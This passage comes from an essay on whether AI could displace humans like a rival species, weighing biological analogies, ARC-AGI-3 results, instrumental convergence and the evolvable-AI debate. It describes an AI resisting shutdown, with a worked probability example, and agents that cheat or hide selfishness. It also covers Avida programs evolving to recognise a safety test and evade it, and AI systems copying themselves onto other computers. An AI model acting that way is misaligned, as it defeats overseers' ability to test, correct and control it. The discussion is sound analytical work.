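Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that the similarity of human brains doesn't show that an engineer who could build a mind like the village idiot's would need only a little more work to build one like Einstein's. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A mechanic can fix a slow one with a broken fuel tank in an afternoon, because the car already contains nearly all the work of designing a fast one. But someone who has built the world's first car, which is just as slow, may be two centuries of engineering away from a rocket car.

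The cleverest people may have better copies of the same brain design, with fewer broken parts, so people with similar brains could still differ widely in ability. Grace's extreme example is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. Machines became more capable than dead people long ago, but this didn't mean they would soon surpass living people.

AI Impacts connects the spread in cognitive ability to mutation–selection balance. If harmful mutations set the spread, its size depends on how often they arise, how much damage they do and how strongly selection acts against them. None of these depends on how hard it is to design an improvement, so people would differ in ability whether that was easy or hard. We would learn just as little about that difficulty from the spread if chance kept many of the variants in the population, as it probably did with the common ones.

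The argument shows that AI need not progress rapidly just because brains are similar, or slowly just because people differ so much. People can directly measure how fast AI systems cross the human range, without relying on genetics.

The spread in human ability may still tell us something about design, and AI Impacts doesn't deny this. For example, if cleverer people simply spend more energy on thinking, that would suggest that larger machines that use more power would also think better. Whether the spread is informative depends on what the genetic variants behind it do. Malawsky and colleagues found that the link with rare damaging variants was stronger among low scorers, while the link with common variants, which grew as the children got older, was stronger among high scorers. Damaging variants may therefore explain more of the difference between a low scorer and an average one than of the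 difference between an average person and Einstein. The second difference could come from many small adjustments that an engineer might be able to copy.

Einstein's brain weighed about 1,230 grams, slightly less than the average for a man, and presumably used about as much energy as anyone else's. A brain can therefore do far better physics than most brains without being larger or using more power. An engineer would find it useful to know that such an arrangement exists, but still wouldn't know how long it would take to find.

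## Which biological limits apply to artificial systems

Many of the biological findings depend on a particular mechanism and apply to AI systems only if those systems share it. For example, large-brained mammals are easy to wipe out because they breed slowly, and human knowledge accumulated slowly partly because every generation has to relearn it.

### Energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which a person has to get from food. One top-end AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and a large model needs several chips. Energy limits AI too, but the limit is easier to raise. A gorilla can't triple what it eats, but a company can buy three times as much electricity if it has the money and the grid can supply it. All 8.3 billion human brains use about 166 gigawatts. The world's data centres, including those that don't run AI, use roughly 50 gigawatts, or between 1 and 2% of the world's electricity.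 They draw on the same grids as homes and factories, so AI and people already compete for electricity.

A machine can still cost more than a person. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a set of 55 games for about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game. ARC Prize had paid its human players about $130 for 90 minutes plus $5 a win, so a 20-minute attempt by a person cost about $30. In another setup, the model cost less when it did more thinking, $26,000 at maximum effort compared with $48,000 at medium effort, because it needed fewer moves.

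### Growth, death and copying

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) lists slow maturation and energy use among the drawbacks that can stop natural selection from favouring intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid such obstacles fairly easily. Training a large model takes months, but its makers only need to train it once and can then copy it. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, and one running copy needs eight. When training ends, the same chips can run 12,500 copies, each with everything the model has learned. The number of copies then depends on the supply of chips, which come from specialized factories that take years to build.

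A person has only one body, but thousands of copies of a model can work at once, and destroying one computer doesn't stop the copies running on others. Models also don't need mates, a shortage of which may have threatened the Neanderthals. However, identical copies share every flaw, so a trick that works on one works on all of them. Ireland's potato crop was similarly vulnerable in the 1840s, when most poor farmers grew clones of the same variety and a single blight ruined them.

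When people die, whatever they knew but hadn't taught or written down is lost. A model's learning is stored as numbers that don't age. But most models stop learning when training ends, and whatever a copy works out during a task is lost afterwards unless something saves it. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort with the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only its own notes. It scored 98.6% when the setup also preserved its earlier reasoning. Similarly, among the students who built virtual totem poles, those who inherited someone else's notes did worse than those who came back themselves.

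Copying an AI model loses nothing, unlike learning a craft from an expert, so a skill can last even if only one model has it. But exact copying doesn't improve the skill. In Henrich's model of culture, progress comes from the few learners who happen to outdo the expert, which identical copies never do. Moving a skill between different models is less reliable than copying one, because engineers usually have to train the second model on the output of the first.

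Human brains follow one plan because sexual reproduction breaks up any new design that needs many parts at once. Engineers can replace a whole design in one step and, unlike natural selection, can accept a version that works worse for a while if it leads to something better. In practice, nearly all leading models use the same basic design, the transformer, and learn from much of the same text. But engineers don't have to keep that design, so we can't use the range of ability among people to estimate how much AI systems could differ.

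AI also has a limit of its own. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if their training covered it and something can check their answers exactly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly expected GPT-6 Astra to do best in such fields and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Gaining control of land and resources is mostly an open-ended task, so while this limit lasts, it may matter more to the second species argument than energy does.

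### Observers and the odds of intelligence

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight and under all the biological limits. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have argued that engineers should therefore be able to produce it before long. Shulman and Bostrom found a gap in this argument. Intelligent beings who study their own past will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether it evolves on every living planet or on only one in a trillion, so they can't tell from this alone how rare it is.

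How serious the gap is depends on an unsettled dispute about what people can infer from their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist, so the fact that humans evolved doesn't show whether intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for theories on which there are many observers. This strongly favours the theory that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be far more observers. But this is an odd way to learn about biology, because it requires almost no biological evidence.

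Clever crows and octopuses are useful evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because people could have existed without them. The last ancestor that humans share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, so complex learning and tool use evolved more than once. That ancestor already had a simple nervous system, though, and the origin of nervous systems could have been a rare accident.

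Timing helps too. Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Of the planets that succeed, the share that do so in the first 80% of the period is therefore:

share = 0.8ⁿ

Intelligent life took about 80% of Earth's habitable period to evolve. If that required seven hard steps, meaning very improbable ones, 21% of planets where intelligent life evolves would produce it that early. With 20 hard steps only about 1% would, so a long series of lucky accidents is unlikely. By similar reasoning, Shulman and Bostrom think the human lineage has probably taken no more than one hard step since it split from the chimpanzee lineage about 6 million years ago.

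Machines already match people at many tasks, so the argument now matters less for whether they can. It still affects how to read the biological record. Mayr noted that high intelligence has evolved only once, but the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. Humanity's record of survival is also biased, because a species that had destroyed itself would have nobody left to study its history.

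### How fast AI crosses the human range

If Yudkowsky's diagram is right about what minds can do, AI should progress very quickly from the level of the least able people to that of the most able. AI Impacts (2020) measured how long this took in several cases, which the table compares with ARC-AGI-3.

| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to better than any person | about 49 years |
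| Go | beginner to better than any person | over 30 years |
| Draughts | beginner to better than any person | over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| Labelling images | untrained person to trained person | 3 years |
| ARC-AGI-3 | below 1% to the median successful player | about 5 months |

In March 2026, the highest score by a leading model on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score by July was 7.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and in November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the setup that preserves reasoning and about 70% with the standard one (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

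The scoring makes the rise look steeper than it was. Each level of a game is scored as follows:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

Here h is the median number of moves among people who succeeded, and a is the number the model needed. A model that takes twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. If two models finished every level, each using a constant multiple of the human number of moves, one scoring 7.8% would be using 3.6 times as many moves as a person, and one scoring 62.7% about 1.3 times as many. An eightfold rise in score could therefore reflect less than a threefold fall in moves. Such a steep scale makes a model's arrival at human level look sudden. momom2 exaggerates this effect in the forum post *momom2's shortform*, complaining that the test comes close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a model matches people.

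The human range on this test is also wide. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 342 attempts by members of the public at 25 of the easier games. Players won 145 of these attempts, and in several they didn't finish a single level. So the models of March 2026 already matched the weakest players. By September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The score is a poor measure of how it compares with the best players, because it gives almost no credit for beating the median.

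Machines may cross the range of human performance quickly because the range is narrow or because progress is fast. To distinguish these explanations, we need to know how fast machines improved outside the range. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), computers rose from a rating of about 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, when they passed the best human. They gained 43 points a year over that period, though the 1957 figure is uncertain. By 2020 they had reached 3,558, a gain of 47 points a year. Progress was about as fast above the human range as within it, and the human range made up three-quarters of the total rise. In image labelling, by contrast, computers took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one.

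The human range is therefore wide in chess and seems narrow in image labelling. ARC-AGI-3 is too new to show how long machines spent below the human range, so it can't show whether the range is wide or narrow on that test. Yudkowsky's diagram was a poor guide to chess, but an AI can now cross much of the human range on a new test in less than a year. Whether the cause is a narrow range or fast progress, people won't get a long warning before AI surpasses human performance.

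### Machines on the line from mouse to Einstein

Chess and puzzle games each have their own scale. To put a machine on Yudkowsky's line, someone would have to combine all such scales into one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that nobody can do this without arbitrary choices. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and there is no neutral way to weight all the possible goals and environments.

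Suppose a machine scores 90 at proving theorems and 10 at handling objects, while a person scores 40 and 80. The person leads 60 to 50 if the two skills are weighted equally, but the machine leads 66 to 52 if theorem proving counts for 70%.

This problem is milder among people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. That need not be true of machines. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, scored badly on games that people can often finish in minutes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, building on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, call this uneven profile "strange intelligence". They conclude that broad ability in a machine can't be inferred from a high IQ score or ruled out by a silly mistake.

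Their argument still allows some rankings, because a system that beats another at every task ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Machines' abilities may also become less uneven, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 within weeks of OpenAI's report. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as brains and machines work differently. That is plausible, but those advantages might have little to do with power.

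The second species argument depends on whether machines outdo people at the skills that give control, such as planning, persuasion, engineering and running organizations. It doesn't require an overall ranking of intelligence. The brown tree snake wiped out most of Guam's forest birds without being more intelligent than a crow in any general sense. An AI could be better than people at all of these skills and still fail at something a child finds easy. Schneider warns that people who expect a humanlike AI to come first could be caught off guard by a superintelligent one.

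### A newcomer built by the incumbent

People design and train AI systems and supply their chips and electricity, whereas Neanderthals had no influence over what *Homo sapiens* was like when it arrived. The closest biological parallel is domestication, but domesticated animals aren't born with human knowledge. A large model starts with much of what people have written down, so it doesn't have to repeat the long history in which humans built up that knowledge.

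AI could be much easier to control than a rival species, because its makers can test a model before they release it, retrain it or shut it down. In the competition equations, they set the newcomer's carrying capacity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that an AI's goals come from its makers. A model trained on human writing may also reason in ways that people can follow, although it also learns from that writing how people protect their computers and where they make mistakes.

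But the dependence may not last. Once a system is public, its makers can't recall it. Faisal reports that all the winning entries in the 2026 ARC Prize contests are open source and can run offline. People may also come to depend on AI. A country that used it to run its hospitals and power grid could not easily switch it off. And machines could eventually take over mining, chipmaking and power generation, which still require many people.

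Domesticated animals' dependence on people can end or become permanent. Pigs and cats that escape often live wild, because they can still feed themselves. The domestic silk moth can't fly and would die out without people. For AI, the equivalent of finding food is maintaining the supply of chips and electricity, and we can't predict from biology when machines will be able to do that without human help.

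## Whether artificial systems would evolve drives to dominate

An AI that could manage without people would still need a reason to take land or resources from them. Animals have such reasons because they evolved to survive and breed. Researchers disagree about whether AI could acquire similar motives, through evolution or in some other way.

### Rank within animal groups

Hens in a flock soon learn which birds they can push away from the food and which they must give way to. Biologists call this ranking a dominance hierarchy. Dominance here means an individual's rank in its own group, not power over another species. High-ranking animals usually get more food, more mates or safer resting places. Low-ranking animals benefit a little too, because they avoid fights they would probably lose.

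An animal's rank usually depends on its size, allies and birth. In a group of clownfish, the largest fish is the breeding female, and the others rank below her in order of size. A spotted hyena cub takes the rank just below its mother's, and it can drive an adult off a carcass because she and her allies support it. Two middling male chimpanzees can overthrow a stronger male by working together.

Cleverness can help an animal become dominant. In the 1960s Mike, a low-ranking chimpanzee whom Jane Goodall was studying in Tanzania, rose to the top by charging at other males while banging empty kerosene cans. But wasps and crayfish, which have tiny brains, also form dominance hierarchies. And among wild great tits near Oxford, good problem-solvers tended to be worse at competing for a place at a feeder.

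### The hawk–dove game

Biologists explain restraint between rivals with the hawk–dove game. Two animals want a prize that would raise the winner's fitness by V. A "hawk" always fights for it, while a "dove" makes threats but retreats if the other attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury that lowers its fitness by C. Two doves each get half the prize on average.

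| Average gain | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C) ÷ 2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V ÷ 2 |

If a share p of the population are hawks, the two types do equally well when:

p × (V − C) ÷ 2 + (1 − p) × V = (1 − p) × V ÷ 2

This gives p = V ÷ C, provided C is larger than V. With V = 4 and C = 10, the population settles at 40% hawks. Above 40%, hawks injure each other so often that doves do better, while below that hawks do better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the mix is evolutionarily stable, which means that rare alternatives can't invade it under the assumptions of the game.

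Each animal in this mix gains an average of 1.2 per contest. In a population of doves, each would gain 2, but a single hawk among them would gain 4, so hawks would spread. Animals can reach the average of 2 if they fight for what they already hold and retreat from what another animal holds. This rule is stable because a hawk that enters such a population gains only 0.5, so rivals can show restraint without any goodwill.

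This restraint depends on the two sides being evenly matched. If one side wins a share w of the fights, a fight brings it on average:

wV − (1 − w)C

With the same V and C, this is positive when w is above 71%. A side that wins 95% of the time gains 3.3 per fight, while its opponent loses 9.3. The weaker side does best to give way every time, roughly the position gorillas are in when loggers arrive, so the stronger side takes everything and rarely has to fight.

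Restraint also fails when the harm from fighting (C) is less than the value of the prize (V). In that case, even equally matched rivals should always fight. An AI that could restore any lost copy from a backup might risk very little in a conflict. But the game assumes that the rivals value the prize, and an AI that didn't want it would have no reason to fight, however easily it could win.

### Motives that need no evolution

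In a Scientific American essay, Zador and LeCun argue that AI would not want to rule. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. In their view, intelligence is a means, like horns, and natural selection separately supplied the goal of survival. They cite female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. They conclude that the drive for dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

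Elephants are good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't make an animal seek rank. But people displaced gorillas to get timber and farmland, not rank. An AI with no urge to dominate could similarly take control of what happens to people if it wanted something they were using.

The usual reply to Zador and LeCun is instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, if it stays switched on and has more resources. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". On this view, even an AI with a harmless goal could resist being switched off.

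Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of finishing a task if it keeps running, and a 10% chance that someone switches it off first. Its chance of success is then 72%. Preventing the shutdown would raise this to 80%, whatever the task is. But if people noticed the attempt and became 30% likely to switch it off, its chance would fall to 56%. An AI whose only goal is to finish its task therefore has a reason to resist when resistance is likely to work. This makes the argument more worrying for more capable systems, whose resistance is more likely to work. An AI that also had the goal of obeying shutdown orders might not resist at all.

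The philosopher Maarten Boudry finds the argument from instrumental convergence weak and speculative. He points out that chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. However, a chess program does protect its queen, because losing the queen usually means losing the game. It doesn't protect its own power supply because it can neither represent nor affect anything beyond the board. An AI that can operate computers and plan in the real world can represent and affect things well beyond a chessboard.

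Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a different objection to instrumental convergence. Real situations have too many possible outcomes for any computer to work out which action best serves a goal, and Heylighen thinks this rules out instrumental convergence. But people can't do that calculation either, and they still realize that money and good health help with most plans. Heylighen's stronger point is that today's language models take their goals from users and would stop if the electricity failed.

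Several AI models deceived people or broke into computer systems in 2026. Training is a more likely source of this behaviour than natural selection, because training rewards models for completing tasks, and none of these models came from a long line of systems that had competed to reproduce.

### Whether AI development is natural selection

AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection in some form.

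| Condition | Animals | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | different designs, training data and instructions |
| Inheritance | genes | reuse of earlier designs, data and sometimes entire models |
| Differences in reproduction | some animals leave more young | people copy and develop successful systems and drop others |

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that this process will favour selfish AI, meaning AI whose behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not it has selfish feelings. Companies and armies that face strong competition will hand more decisions to AI agents and adopt the most effective ones. An agent that breaks rules when it can get away with it has more options than one that never breaks them, so it will often do better. Agents that are hard to switch off will also outlast those that are easy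 to switch off.

Suppose agents that cheat produce 5% more copies per generation than honest ones. Starting from 1% of the population, they would become the majority after about 94 generations, or three months if companies updated their agents daily. But if inspectors remove a share d of the cheats in every generation, cheating spreads only if:

1.05 × (1 − d) > 1

If inspectors caught 5% of the cheats each time, the cheats would decline. Whether selection favours selfish AI therefore depends on how well people can detect selfishness and how consistently they act on it.

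### The comparison with domesticated animals

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich say they think people already do this kind of inspection. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but so does dog breeding, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by refusing to breed from aggressive ones. The important question is who controls reproduction, a test of domestication that *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* traces back to the 19th century. AI passes this test so far, because people decide which models to build, release and retire.

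Boudry and Friederich claim that selection by people, unlike blind selection, has no general tendency to produce selfishness. They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI to kill.

Hendrycks expects competition to force developers to accept dangerous traits. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies competed. Passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am. This is a useful reply to the claim that competition always erodes safety, but a plane crash is obvious and investigators can usually find the cause. An AI that misled its users might keep selling well if they didn't notice.

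The philosophers also consider an AI that understands what its makers are selecting for and hides its selfishness. They object that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the scenario can't explain where selfishness comes from. This is correct about natural selection but less reassuring about AI in general, because training could make an AI selfish and deception could then protect that selfishness.

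Some biologists dispute the definition of domestication behind the comparison. Lord, Larson and colleagues argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (2025) that domestic species arose through a wider range of interactions than human control. Wolves, for example, may have started adapting to people by scavenging near human camps, before anyone bred them. AI could also adapt to people in ways nobody chose. Heylighen thinks that selecting AI to please users makes it submissive, but also leads chatbots to flatter people and confirm their delusions.

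### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, gave a stronger warning in *PNAS* in April 2026. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, argues that AI systems able to undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. In its "breeder" scenario, people decide which systems reproduce. In its "ecosystem" scenario, AI systems reproduce in an open environment that nobody controls, and whatever spreads best becomes common. Boudry and Friederich agree that the ecosystem scenario, which they call "going feral", would be very dangerous.

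Müller and colleagues think even the breeder scenario could go wrong. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait makes an animal harder to control, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape. Boudry replies that ability doesn't create a desire to escape. Both points can be true, and together they imply that greater ability makes any unwanted motive more dangerous, wherever it came from.

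Attempts at control can also backfire. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares them to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria unless they kill all of them. In the example above, ordinary cheats will decline if inspectors remove 10% of them. But if a new kind of cheat is harder to spot and inspectors catch only 2%, its numbers will grow by about 3% per generation. A system can also be dangerous without being intelligent, as Guam's tree snake was. The centre's example is the rabies virus, which changes the behaviour of mammals far more complex than itself.

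The two sides disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and modify. Müller and colleagues think the development of these models resembles an ecosystem more than a farm, because so many users and competitors influence which versions spread. Boudry compares it to the work of the many separate breeders who produced medieval crops and dogs, and argues that breeders with different tastes are unlikely to all produce the same selfish type. His argument holds only where their tastes differ, and nearly every user wants AI to be cheap.

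### Evolution inside computers

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a market rewards low cost. They gave 20 AI agents the same hard arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that used a rewritten version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents.

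In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, they paid nothing for mistakes but one unit for each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. For comparison, the researchers ran a version without money, in which they replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
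|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Random replacement | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Under the token charge, the average starting agent lost about 209 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents that wrote less survived longer but made more mistakes, because the model is better at arithmetic when it writes out its working. By the end, some agents had instructions to be "a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder.

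Nobody told the agents how the market worked or whether their answers were right, so they couldn't have planned this. The researchers set the rules, which makes the experiment a breeder scenario, but it still produced a trait that the rules didn't reward and that no customer would want. This weakens the assurance that human selection will produce what people want, although fining the agents for mistakes was enough to make them accurate. The result isn't evidence for a drive to dominate, because the agents had no means of seizing resources or resisting removal.

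Programs that copy themselves have evolved traits closer to the ones Hendrycks fears. Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual world in which short programs competed for memory and processing time. The original program had 80 instructions, including the code to copy itself. Before long, parasites of about 45 instructions appeared. They had lost the copying code and used their neighbours' instead, which let them reproduce faster. Some hosts evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites.

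Another experiment shows how selection can defeat a safety test. The computer scientist Charles Ofria, who used a similar system called Avida, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Although the programs were far too simple to understand that anyone was testing them, they evolved to recognize the test environment and stop copying themselves there, then reproduce quickly in the main population.

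These results support Müller and colleagues' claim that selfish and deceptive behaviour can evolve without intelligence. But Ray and Ofria let their programs reproduce automatically for many generations, and companies don't yet do that with their leading models. Müller and colleagues' closest example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a language model to rewrite coding agents and keeps the promising versions. Boudry points out that people still choose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce.

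### How close AI is to going feral

Boudry condensed his criticisms into a letter, published in *PNAS* in July 2026, and argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

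To evolve drives to dominate, AI systems would have to do more than copy themselves. The copies would also have to differ in ways they passed on, find computers to run on, and reproduce faster than people deleted them. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators need a way to measure when a system has enough of these abilities to be dangerous. Without one, neither side of the debate can show how close AI is to that point.

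Müller and colleagues also argue that developers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and may miss rare failures. If a model failed disastrously in one task in a million, testers who tried 10,000 tasks would have a 1% chance of seeing a failure. A million copies that each did one task a day would together produce about one such failure a day. Boudry accepts this problem but notes that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genes. But breeders' mistakes couldn't spread as fast as a faulty model can.

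In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that current models don't really deceive anyone. A moth whose wings mimic a predator's eyes has more offspring if the trick works, but a language model gains nothing from a successful lie. Its makers are also likely to train the habit out of the next version. This is a good reason to doubt that today's models have evolved interests of their own. Whether they have such interests matters less to a person who believes the lie, and Boudry concedes that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

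Boudry expects that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or through deliberate release. He compares the likely result to the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But that rule is weakest when a parasite has other hosts, as the amphibian fungus does. A feral AI would depend on people only while they ran the power stations and chip factories. Both sides want governments to ban the release of AI agents that copy themselves.

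### Successors that AI designs

AI could also escape human control without evolving blindly. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes selection among existing systems from two faster processes. In the first, systems can inherit what earlier ones learned, which animals can't do through their genes. In the second, systems can decide for themselves where to search for improvements. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) similarly replaces random mutation with deliberate design by the previous generation.

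Boudry and Friederich think a highly intelligent AI would plan its own development instead of leaving it to blind selection, so it would have no particular reason to become selfish. This seems right for a single AI with no rivals. But if many AIs designed successors independently, the descendants of those that made the most successors, and made them good at producing more, would still become the most common. Each AI could plan its own line without any of them controlling the overall result, just as companies plan their own products without controlling the market.

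### Humans and AI as a single unit

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that people and AI could come to depend on each other so heavily that selection acts on them as one unit. Something similar happened when a microbe began living inside another and its descendants became mitochondria, which supply energy to the cells of animals and plants.

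*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how information is stored and passed on, such as writing, from changes that also create a new unit of selection. AI has clearly brought the first kind of change. The second would require combinations of people and AI to reproduce together and pass on their shared traits. A cell passes its mitochondria to its daughter cells, but children don't inherit their parents' AI systems, and people can switch models whenever they like.

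If such a unit did form, people could lose control even if neither side defeated the other. Mitochondria, for example, have lasted well over a billion years and exist in enormous numbers, but they have lost nearly all their genes and can't survive outside the cell. The cell largely determines when they multiply and when it destroys them.
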